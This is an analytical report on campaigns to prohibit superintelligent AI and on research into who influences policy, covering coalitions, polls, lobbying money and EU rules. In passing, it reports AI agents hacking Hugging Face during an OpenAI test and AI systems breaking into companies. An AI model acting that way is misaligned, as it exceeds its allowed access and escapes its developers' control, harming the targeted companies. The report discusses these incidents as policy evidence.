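The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists about 40 signatory organisations. The labour signatories are the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA. The religious signatories include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed, as did Progressive Democrats of America, Common Cause and several parents' groups. Individual endorsers range from Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former adviser, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

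The list is less broad than it appears, because about half the organisations already worked on AI or technology and none is a church with its own congregations. Walter Kim, who heads the National Association of Evangelicals, endorsed the declaration as an individual.

### Could anyone measure the two conditions?

The declaration does not specify how to establish a scientific consensus. A government could survey AI researchers, but counting opinions can hide a serious risk. Suppose 90 per cent of researchers think superintelligence would be perfectly safe, and the other 10 per cent see a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Many people would call that a consensus, yet the average estimate of the risk is 2 per cent (0.1 × 20), which few people would accept when boarding a plane. Asking each researcher for a probability would be better, but the government would still have to decide how much risk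 to allow.

It would also have to decide whose opinion counts. Company researchers have the best evidence and the largest financial stake. The United Nations has an independent scientific panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". Such a panel could assess the evidence for governments, as climate scientists do. But climate scientists can measure warming that has already happened, while nobody can observe a superintelligent system until one exists. Nuclear regulators approve reactors before they run, using calculated odds of an accident, but they can test the parts and study other reactors. AI researchers would have to judge from weaker systems, which might behave differently.

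Public support is easier to measure, though the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) gave 1,004 likely American voters pairs of opposing statements to choose between. It found that 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe, and 83 per cent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. With a sample of that size, chance would usually shift a result by no more than three percentage points, so the wording probably matters more. Few AI executives, for example, would disagree that humans should stay in control. An NBC News poll in 2025 found the public almost evenly split on AI in general, with 44 per cent expecting it to improve their lives and 42 per cent expecting the opposite. The two polls are compatible, because someone can expect to benefit from AI and still want limits on it.

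A legislature would have to define "strong" support and decide whether Americans alone could give it for everyone else. It would also have to expect heavy advertising, since companies could get the prohibition lifted by changing people's minds. A citizens' assembly of the kind Landemore favours would be harder to sway, because its members would spend weeks hearing from both sides.

The vague conditions helped the coalition grow, because people who think superintelligence can never be safe could sign alongside people who want a few more years of testing. But if nobody could ever certify that the conditions had been met, the prohibition would be permanent in practice, despite Russell's description of it.

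### Who organised the campaign and paid for it

FLI published the 2025 statement, released the declaration and organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. It has more than 35 full-time staff. Most of its wealth came from a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum network. The gift brought in about $665 million in 2021. In February 2026 FLI began an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which elected senators that year.

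FLI's partners also recruited the general public. Ekō, a group that runs online petitions, says on its page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* that the people behind the text asked it to help build the largest public campaign on AI in history. Scripps News reported in *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) that millions of people had backed the demand by September. That is weak evidence of support for prohibiting superintelligence, because one version of Ekō's petition asks people to agree that AI should serve humanity and that governments should hold companies accountable, and the superintelligence principle appears only in the longer text.

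On the day of the assembly, more than 50 organisations launched a separate body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, as announced in Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Aguirre is one of the coalition's founders. The coalition lists five organisations on its steering committee, none of them a church or a union: FLI, Project Liberty, Omidyar, Ergo Impact and Mila, the Canadian AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded.

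### Do the members act for themselves?

The best evidence of independence from FLI comes from the evangelicals. Johnnie Moore, president of the Congress of Christian Leaders, was one of the two evangelicals who wrote to Trump about smarter-than-human machines months before FLI published its 2025 statement.

The unions have long worked on AI without FLI, but mostly on jobs and pay. SAG-AFTRA helped found an annual union summit on technology around 2019, and its contracts and the unions' California bills deal with how employers use AI. The teachers' union also has ties to AI companies. In 2025 it set up a training academy with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it later reached an agreement with Microsoft to keep students' data out of AI training.

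The speakers at the assembly had different priorities too. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, previewed a programme with Bannon, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, told Curi that she wanted politicians to treat safety as seriously as innovation. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. Representative Greg Casar called in his speech for an end to the AI arms race (Common Dreams, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly*, 2026).

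None of these aims conflicts with stopping superintelligence, but Congress could satisfy Garcia and Weingarten without doing anything about it. There is little sign that any of the three labour signatories has made the prohibition its own cause by putting it to a members' vote, spending money on it or refusing to endorse candidates who opposed it. The unions and churches would probably still have campaigned on AI without FLI's staff and money, but they seem unlikely to have drafted a joint demand about superintelligence.

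### The argument over extinction

The campaign brought together people who had disagreed for years about which dangers of AI matter most. At the British government's 2023 summit on the safety of frontier AI, civil society groups including the AI Now Institute, an American research group, issued a statement asking for rules on well-established harms first. Their examples included software that affects workers' pay and systems that decide who receives social benefits. Earlier that year, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers had criticised FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause because it dwelt on hypothetical systems while companies were already exploiting workers and taking people's data.

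On this view, talk of extinction helps AI companies. It makes their products sound powerful and therefore very valuable, and regulators focused on that risk may leave ordinary hiring software alone. Large companies could even welcome strict licences, since small rivals would struggle to afford them.

Others answer that the danger is real, and that a warning can be true even if it suits a company. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the 2025 statement, and a prohibition would have stopped the companies' most ambitious projects. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. The incident shows that a developer can lose control of an existing system, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

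Governments would need both a prohibition on superintelligence and rules for benefits systems. The critics are right that a prohibition would do nothing for someone wrongly refused by a benefits system, but rules for those systems would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous model. The two measures compete mainly for attention and legislators' time.

The two camps have moved closer. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, objected in 2023 that warnings about extinction overlooked people AI was already harming, but in 2026 she endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, raised both concerns in September, when he warned of existential risk and of the almost unlimited power that a handful of men hold over AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The Elders, a group of former world leaders, still put military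 AI, surveillance and data centres' use of water and power at the top of their own declaration. One of them, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, had also signed the 2025 statement.

### The call for a moratorium

On 29 September 2026, groups that work on digital rights, labour, racial justice and the environment called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI, which was much more than FLI had asked for. More than 60 organisations and experts signed, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The next day the Centre published an opinion piece, *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The full text of the call appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories cite the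 possible threat to humanity's existence alongside fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs.

They set five conditions for lifting the moratorium. Independent assessors would have to certify advanced models, and the means of containing them and shutting them down, before release. Companies would have to disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests. Companies and their executives would face civil and criminal liability for failing to prevent harm. Governments would prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control and strictly limit AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

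An inspector could check most of these conditions more easily than whether a scientific consensus exists. The moratorium itself would be far harder to win, because it covers any advanced model that could cause severe or widespread harm, probably including products people already depend on. The signatories also asked investors to stop financing frontier AI, a decision that governments do not control. But they offered investors no reason to give up the profits and could not penalise those who refused.

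In July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow AI development (Hsiao (2026), in *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). They wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune (2026) reported. Elon Musk joined Altman in supporting Amodei's September call for a slower pace, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). This support from inside the industry made it harder to dismiss the campaigners as ignorant of the technology, but it also makes it harder to tell how much influence the campaigners themselves had.

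### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Sanders and Casar introduced a bill close to the coalition's main demand. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people use today. Any such law carries that risk, because it has to stop developers before they finish building a dangerous system, and the early signs of danger may also appear in useful products.

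Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. According to Newsweek, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban. Casar had already named a smaller goal for the next Congress, a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI.

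This narrower ban has support across the campaign. The declaration and the moratorium call both include a version of it, and Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to adopt one. The ban would not require anyone to measure public opinion. But laboratories already use AI to write code and run experiments, so legislators would still have to specify how much of this work humans must do or check.

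### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the same day as the moratorium call, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments and does not prohibit smarter-than-human systems.

The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards. The declaration had asked for independent oversight with the power to prohibit a system. Auditors hired by the companies may find problems, but they do not fill the role of the witness that Landemore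 thinks rival laboratories need.

According to reports, the parties to the accord were the companies and the administration. There is no sign that a church or union helped negotiate it, although several of their leaders had spoken in Washington two weeks earlier.

The campaign may have helped bring about the accord. Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the day before the assembly, and signed the accord 15 days later. The assembly included Bannon and evangelical leaders, whose followers Trump needs, and their presence probably made it harder for Republicans to treat AI safety as a left-wing cause. But Trump had other reasons to act. AI systems had broken into real companies, the heads of leading laboratories had asked for a slower pace, and an election was approaching. The administration had also intervened before the assembly, when Anthropic suspended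 two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Some agreement with the companies was therefore likely even without the coalition, and none of the accord's published terms is distinctively the coalition's.

Trump has resisted stronger measures. At the United Nations in September, he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, in the same week that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. In November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Other countries could adopt one of Aguirre's proposals without Washington, by shutting companies out of their markets for failing basic safety requirements. A large market such as the European Union could put real pressure on a company this way, but it would lose access to the company's models.

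FLI considers the November elections a victory. Writing for the group in *Statement*, Kleinman (2026) said that voters in both conservative and liberal states had chosen candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money. He gave no figures, and voters had many other reasons for their choices. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator who made AI safety central to his campaign for Congress, had lost his primary in June. Supporters of the Nuclear Freeze also won most of their referendums in 1982, but Congress then funded new missiles. If Casar brings his ban on recursive self-improvement to a vote in 2027, the result will better show how many new members support the campaign's demands.

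## What statistical studies say about who influences policy

Famous cases leave out most failed attempts to influence policy, so political scientists have also studied large numbers of policy decisions, including many where nothing changed, to see who got what they wanted.

### Citizens, the affluent and organised groups

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 questions from American opinion polls between 1981 and 2002 about whether people favoured specific changes in federal policy. They estimated support for each change among people on a middle income and those at the 90th income percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

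For organised groups, they counted how many powerful lobbies and big-spending industries were on each side of a proposal. The proposal's score was ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1), where F is the number in favour and O is the number opposed, with lukewarm groups counted as half. Because of the logarithms, each extra group on a side changes the score less. If nobody is opposed, the first group in favour adds 0.69 and the eleventh adds only 0.09.

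Average citizens often win because they agree with the affluent, so counting their wins reveals little about their influence. Gilens and Page instead used a regression, which in effect compares proposals that had similar support from the affluent and from lobbies but different support from average citizens. The views of average citizens made almost no difference. A proposal had about a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or most of them wanted it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent when support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, and from 16 to 47 per cent when lobbies went from strongly opposed to strongly in favour.

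Gilens and Page concluded that groups with mass memberships, such as unions, had "little or no independent influence", but the effect they estimated for these groups was statistically significant and more than half that of business groups (0.24 against 0.43). An average mass group seemed about as influential as an average business group. Business had more influence overall mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each issue.

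Other researchers have mostly challenged the result about income. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, reanalysed the same questions and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 89.6 per cent of them. The two groups disagreed on only 185 questions, and middle-income people got their way on 87 of those, or 47 per cent. The affluent did have more success in getting new policies adopted. Changes that only they wanted passed 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those that only middle-income people wanted.

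When two groups agree this often, researchers can't easily tell from a regression which one the government followed. Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the method can badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) examined 49 Senate votes in *The Party or the Purse?* and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent.

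These replies cast doubt on the idea that the affluent alone decide policy, but they have less to do with organised groups. Opinion and lobbying together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, which is a larger problem for anyone using the study to judge unions or churches. The study also included only the most powerful lobbies, so it cannot show how a small campaign group or a letter from economists would fare.

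The strongest pattern in the data is that policy change of any kind is difficult. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43 per cent of the time. When the affluent and the lobbies both strongly supported one, the government still adopted it only 56 per cent of the time.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had worked on most recently, so that the study would cover ordinary political fights as well as famous ones. They then followed the resulting 98 issues for four years. The side with more money, lobbyists and members had at most a modest advantage. Not much happened on most of the issues, according to a Cato Institute review.

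The researchers' explanation is that existing policy already reflects the advantages wealthy groups had in the past. These groups often need only to defend existing policy, and their opponents can sometimes defend it too. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) points out that the answer also depends on the measure. Gilens and Page counted which leading groups took a side, while Baumgartner's team compared the resources of the two sides. Having several important groups on one's side may matter more than outspending the other side.

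Hojnacki, Berry and other members of the team later wrote that business tends to win when nobody opposes it, or when its opponents lack the resources to fight in every committee, agency and court.

Opponents are especially likely to be absent when agencies write detailed regulations. An American agency usually publishes a draft rule, invites comments from anyone, and then issues a final version. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They coded whether each comment asked for more regulation or less, and compared the draft rule with the final one. Rules moved in the direction business commenters wanted, but other commenters had no comparable effect. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

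The White House budget office reviews important rules before they take effect, which gives lobbyists another chance to influence them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 of these reviews. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Non-business groups may do better as part of a mixed coalition. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy*, Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. The unions, religious bodies and parents' groups behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration form such a coalition, but Dwidar studied comments on specific draft rules, and the declaration is a list of principles.

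Business fares worse in the European Union, at least by one measure. In *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall examined 70 laws proposed between 2008 and 2010 and the positions of more than 1,000 companies and other groups. They placed each group's position, the existing law and the final law on a scale, then checked whether the final law was closer to the group's position than the existing law was. Citizens' groups were more successful than business. The European Commission and Parliament often wanted new rules, and companies were trying to prevent them. Companies lost less on proposals that caused little conflict.

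### Why success is not the same as influence

The European study measured success, meaning how well an outcome matched a group's wishes. Influence is the part of that match that the group caused. Suppose the Commission proposes a rule that rates 80 on a scale from 0 (no rule) to 100 (the strictest rule anyone has suggested). Companies want 0, and the final law comes out at 40. Measuring the companies' influence requires comparing the law with what it would have been without their lobbying. If it would have stayed at 80, they moved it 40 points in their favor, even though it is still 40 points stricter than they wanted.

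A group can also succeed without having any influence, because someone more powerful wanted the same thing. It can raise its success rate by supporting only bills that are likely to pass. Gilens and Page therefore warn against judging groups by their "batting average."

Another problem, as Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) point out, is that most studies start from the questions politicians are already discussing, so they miss a group's power to decide which problems Congress takes up at all. If a company keeps a question off the agenda, there is no vote or amendment to count. Baumgartner's team found that the concerns of poor people hardly appeared among the issues lobbyists worked on.

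Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that when historians of American policy credit interest groups with a major change, they often name advocacy groups instead of the far more numerous business groups. But historians mostly write about changes that happened, and much business lobbying tries to stop change. Their judgements are therefore better evidence of who wins new laws than of who has the most power.

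Most of these studies still agree that it is easier to prevent a change than to win one, and that business has its clearest advantage where few others take part. In the United States, companies can generally build more powerful AI unless the government stops them, so a group that wants a moratorium has to win a change, while a developer only has to prevent one. Opponents of the supersonic airliner had the easier task because they only had to block its funding.

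### Who takes part in government consultations on AI?

No comparable study has yet followed hundreds of AI policies from proposal to outcome, but researchers have looked at earlier stages. *Lost in Translation* compares three official consultations held in 2023 and 2024: an American one on AI models that anyone can download, a Colombian one on a national plan for ethical AI, and an Australian one on responsible AI. The researchers grouped respondents by type and looked for evidence that officials had used their comments.

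| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses received | 326 | 73 | 510 (447 published) |
| Individuals | 74% | 1% | 36% |
| Companies | 9% | 25% (private sector) | 24% |
| Universities and research bodies | 8% | 58% | 15% |
| Non-profits and civil society | 5% | 4% | 14% |

Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its draft plan and published the final version six days after the consultation closed, with the structure and content unchanged. Officials in the United States said they had listened to concerns but did not explain how comments had affected their report. Australia did more, holding meetings as well as taking written comments, publishing a response, and setting up a temporary expert group that commenters had asked for.

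The researchers' conclusion that officials were not really listening seems harsh on Australia, and their method cannot settle the question. They relied on what governments disclosed and, unlike Yackee and Yackee, did not code each request and compare it with the final policy. In the United States, for example, many anonymous commenters wanted AI models to remain open, and in July 2024 the government recommended against restricting them for the time being. Nobody can tell from the published record whether the comments influenced that recommendation.

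American states have also set up committees to study AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found such committees in 31 states and analysed the 18 that had published reports. For each of nine areas, such as health and education, they scored a report 0 if it ignored AI's benefits, 1 if it mentioned them briefly and 2 if it discussed them in depth. They scored risks the same way. Benefits scored higher than risks. In health, for example, benefits scored 23 out of a possible 36 points and risks scored 17. No report mentioned any risk to agriculture.

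The researchers also compared the reports with a database of risks drawn from academic and other literature. Half the reports discussed AI that works worse for some groups of people, compared with 17 per cent of the documents in the database. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which appeared in 48 per cent of the documents.

The committees' membership may help explain this emphasis. New Jersey's committee said it wanted to help underserved communities, but 19 of its 35 outside contributors came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Most of the state committees heard more from industry and government than from unions or community groups. The researchers did not test whether committees with more industry members produced more favourable reports, so the link is unproven.

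They also coded what committees recommended, not what states later did. Many of the recommendations were for more education, more study or another committee. A state may also act later on a risk that its report doesn't mention. California's report dates from 2023, and in 2025 the state passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

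*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines what legislators say about AI and jobs, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The researchers searched by keyword for speeches that might be about AI, then used one of Google's Gemini models to identify the 5,317 that dealt with AI and work, about one in 285 of all the speeches. A researcher also checked 538 speeches by hand, and the researcher's judgement of whether a speech was relevant matched the model's classification almost 98 per cent of the time.

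The model also coded what speakers wanted governments to do:

- About 55 per cent of the responses they mentioned involved investing in AI or encouraging its use.
- Regulation or restriction made up 22 per cent, and training 21 per cent.
- Compensation, such as income support or shorter working hours, made up only 2 per cent.

The parties disagreed more about regulation than about training. Radical left parties mostly described AI as a threat to workers and wanted to restrict it. Conservative, liberal and radical right parties mostly wanted to promote it, and social democrats leaned the same way. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition.

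Unions could take some encouragement from the speeches, because the share of AI debate about work rose from 18 per cent in 2023 to 34 per cent in early 2026. But 36 per cent of the calls for regulation concerned copyright, media and creative work, and only 13 per cent concerned software that manages or monitors staff. This may be partly because writers and artists have campaigned loudly on copyright. Chueri and Törnberg warn that speeches are not policy, and they did not record who had lobbied the speakers, so their results are evidence about agenda-setting but cannot show which groups set the agenda.

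### Companies and the European Union's AI rules

The best evidence of company influence comes from the EU, where campaigners and journalists have obtained lobbying documents. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), Billy Perrigo of *Time* reported on a paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in 2022. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category that carries strict duties. The final AI Act does not put them in that category.

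OpenAI succeeded on that point, but other companies and some officials also wanted it. Companies lost a larger argument over whether rules for general-purpose models should be binding. The Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no specific rules for such models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed relying on codes of conduct, an approach that the French developer Mistral favoured, but the final Act imposed binding duties, with extra ones for the most powerful models. The Act was stricter on developers than the first draft but more lenient than the strictest proposals.

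A code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it between late 2024 and July 2025, with about 1,000 participants. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the developers got their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants had far less chance to speak. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks developers had to assess to an optional list. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, but participants on either side could confirm the unequal access.

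It is harder to show that the workshops caused the change. The drafters had their own reasons to focus on a few catastrophic risks, and the final code kept safety duties that companies disliked. Meta refused to sign it. The evidence about the workshops is still stronger than a count of lobbyists, because it connects a request, a meeting and a change in the text. But it covers only one law, and campaigners have mostly published the examples from it that worried them.

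### Technologies that societies held back

Some researchers have collected cases in which people stopped using a technology or never developed one they could have. In *Paths Untaken*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2022) argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because an abandoned technology leaves little to notice. For example, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than President Kennedy feared in 1963.

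AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has run a similar project on "resisted technological temptations", which are technologies that people avoided or greatly slowed even though someone had a strong incentive to pursue them. Its case studies include nuclear power in the United States, experiments to cool the climate, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

These collections are good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable. They cannot show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers chose cases in which it did. They also include some technologies whose slowdown helped nobody. For example, deliberately infecting volunteers could have sped up vaccine trials and saved lives in the Covid-19 pandemic, though the practice may sound alarming.

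The causes of restraint are also hard to separate, so a list of restrained technologies does not show which mattered most. American protesters opposed nuclear power throughout the 1970s, but electricity companies had also begun cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because costs had risen and demand was growing more slowly than expected. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons relied on an American promise to defend them, signed a treaty against acquiring the weapons, or decided the cost was too high.

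Comparing the same technology in several countries works better. *Political Opportunity Structures and Protest* (Kitschelt 1986) compares campaigns against nuclear power in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. All four countries had active movements, but the French one changed policy least. Kitschelt attributed this to France's centralised government, which gave opponents few ways to influence its decisions and could carry out its plans despite them. In the United States and West Germany, opponents could delay reactors through courts and licensing hearings. Four countries are a small sample, and they differed in their energy needs. Such a comparison would be harder still for frontier AI, because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models.

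## What makes it hard for outsiders to stay engaged with frontier AI

Frontier AI changes every few months, and the companies that build it decide how much to explain. A union or church that wins a rule may soon no longer understand the systems the rule covers. Opponents of nuclear power, by contrast, could spend years fighting one reactor whose design barely changed.

### Knowledge

AIDS activists could teach themselves virology from published journals, but people outside the AI companies cannot study the strongest models in the same way, because developers use them privately before releasing them. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good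 at finding flaws in software, to selected companies and organisations but not to the public. The companies also run most of the safety tests and choose which results to publish.

Courses in "AI literacy" do little to help outsiders stay engaged with frontier AI. *AI Literacy* (Lund and Teel, 2026) examined four teaching frameworks, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four taught people to use AI carefully and check its answers, but none covered in any depth how people could help govern it. That is a fair criticism, but a union doesn't need all its members to understand how a company trains a model, as long as it has a few specialists whom it trusts and who have access to the models.

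Some outside specialists have had access to frontier AI systems. In 2023 Britain created what is now the AI Security Institute and staffed it with technical researchers. In 2025 OpenAI let the institute and its American counterpart test ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate websites for its user. The American institute found two security flaws that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The testing made the product safer, but neither institute had the power to keep it off the market.

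Private testers depend even more on a company's goodwill. METR, for example, examined GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI shared information that outsiders rarely see, and METR judged the model unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways it had investigated. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Nothing suggests that the staff changed the findings, but a union relying on the report would have to trust that they hadn't.

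A legal right of access would remove the need for an invitation. Since August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. This power is only four months old, so it is too early to judge how well it works. Unions and churches would still depend on what the office chose to publish.

### Speed

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, an average of one model every two months. At that pace, it would release about 24 more during the screenwriters' current four-year contract. Churches often take years to reach decisions too. In October 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Pope Francis opened a synod on how the Catholic Church makes decisions. He closed it in October 2024.

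Government consultations are faster, but models change during them too. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. It received more than 8,700, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). Between the invitation and the plan's publication in July, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3.

This comparison exaggerates the problem for some rules. The writers' guild's 2023 clause that AI is not a writer applies to any model, and so does a worker's right to have a human review a dismissal. Speed matters more when a rule depends on what a system can do, such as a list of dangerous capabilities or a safety test that newer models pass easily. The guild tried to keep up by meeting the studios at least twice a year, but it did not win the right to be told about licences for AI training until its 2026 contract.

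A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations, can be much quicker than a synod. Taiwan held one on false information and AI in March 2024, while Audrey Tang was digital minister. The government texted 200,000 random phone numbers, and 447 people, selected to resemble the population, met online in small groups for a day. Scammers had been using faked celebrity videos in advertisements, and according to Tang, participants wanted platforms to verify who was behind each advertisement or, if they failed to, share responsibility for victims' losses.

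Less than four months later, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties. It requires large platforms to verify advertisers and disclose when an advertisement uses an AI-generated likeness, and it can make them liable for losses. The ministry that called the assembly already wanted to act, and public anger about the scams was growing, so some law would probably have passed anyway. The assembly more plausibly helped the government defend strict terms against the platforms.

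Belgium's experience was less encouraging. About 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in early 2024 to advise on the European Union's approach to AI. Negotiators had settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence the most important decision on its subject. Its report went to the Belgian government as a contribution to future EU policy. The panel's question was also broader than the one given to Taiwan's assembly, which had a minister ready to draft a law.

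Neither assembly dealt with whether a company should train or release a more powerful model. A government could ask an assembly that question, but would need the legal power to act on the answer.

### Money

Companies can afford to send someone to every hearing for years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million lobbying the federal government between July and September 2026, nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same three months, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

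The industry has also put money into elections. By late September, its companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups connected with the industry, according to *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on such money. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million to support AI or in response to it in races for 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

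Unions can match these sums in total. The Service Employees International Union planned to spend $200 million on the 2024 elections, and OpenSecrets counts roughly $50 million a year in federal lobbying by American unions. But unions have to divide their money among campaigns on wages, health care, pensions, immigration and technology, while an AI super PAC can concentrate on one subject. Groups that work mainly on AI are usually much smaller. The Future of Life Institute is wealthy, but its $8 million advertising budget was about a tenth of what the super PACs spent.

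The AI industry is divided over regulation. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, favours light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Campaigners for regulation therefore have a wealthy ally, but they also want to regulate that ally's products.

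So far the spending has produced few visible victories. The largest fight was over Alex Bores's campaign in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner also campaigned on AI safety. In November Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

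Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. He interprets this as a retreat from an angry public. Spending on safe seats may also be a sensible way to buy goodwill, since those candidates will almost certainly be in Congress when the next AI bill arrives, and that kind of influence would not show up in election results.

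Public funding is one possible remedy. The EU already pays part of the cost for consumer and union organisations to join the committees that write technical standards, including those that explain how to comply with the AI Act. The consumer group ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation can attend meetings and submit comments, but only national standards bodies vote. The committees working on the AI Act standards missed their April 2025 deadline, and that November the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. Even with EU funding, consumer and union groups have to keep paying staff during these delays.

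Private foundations have offered larger sums. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for work on AI in the public interest. This is new money for civil society, but foundations can change their priorities at will, and the groups they fund must answer to them as well as to their own members.

### Attention

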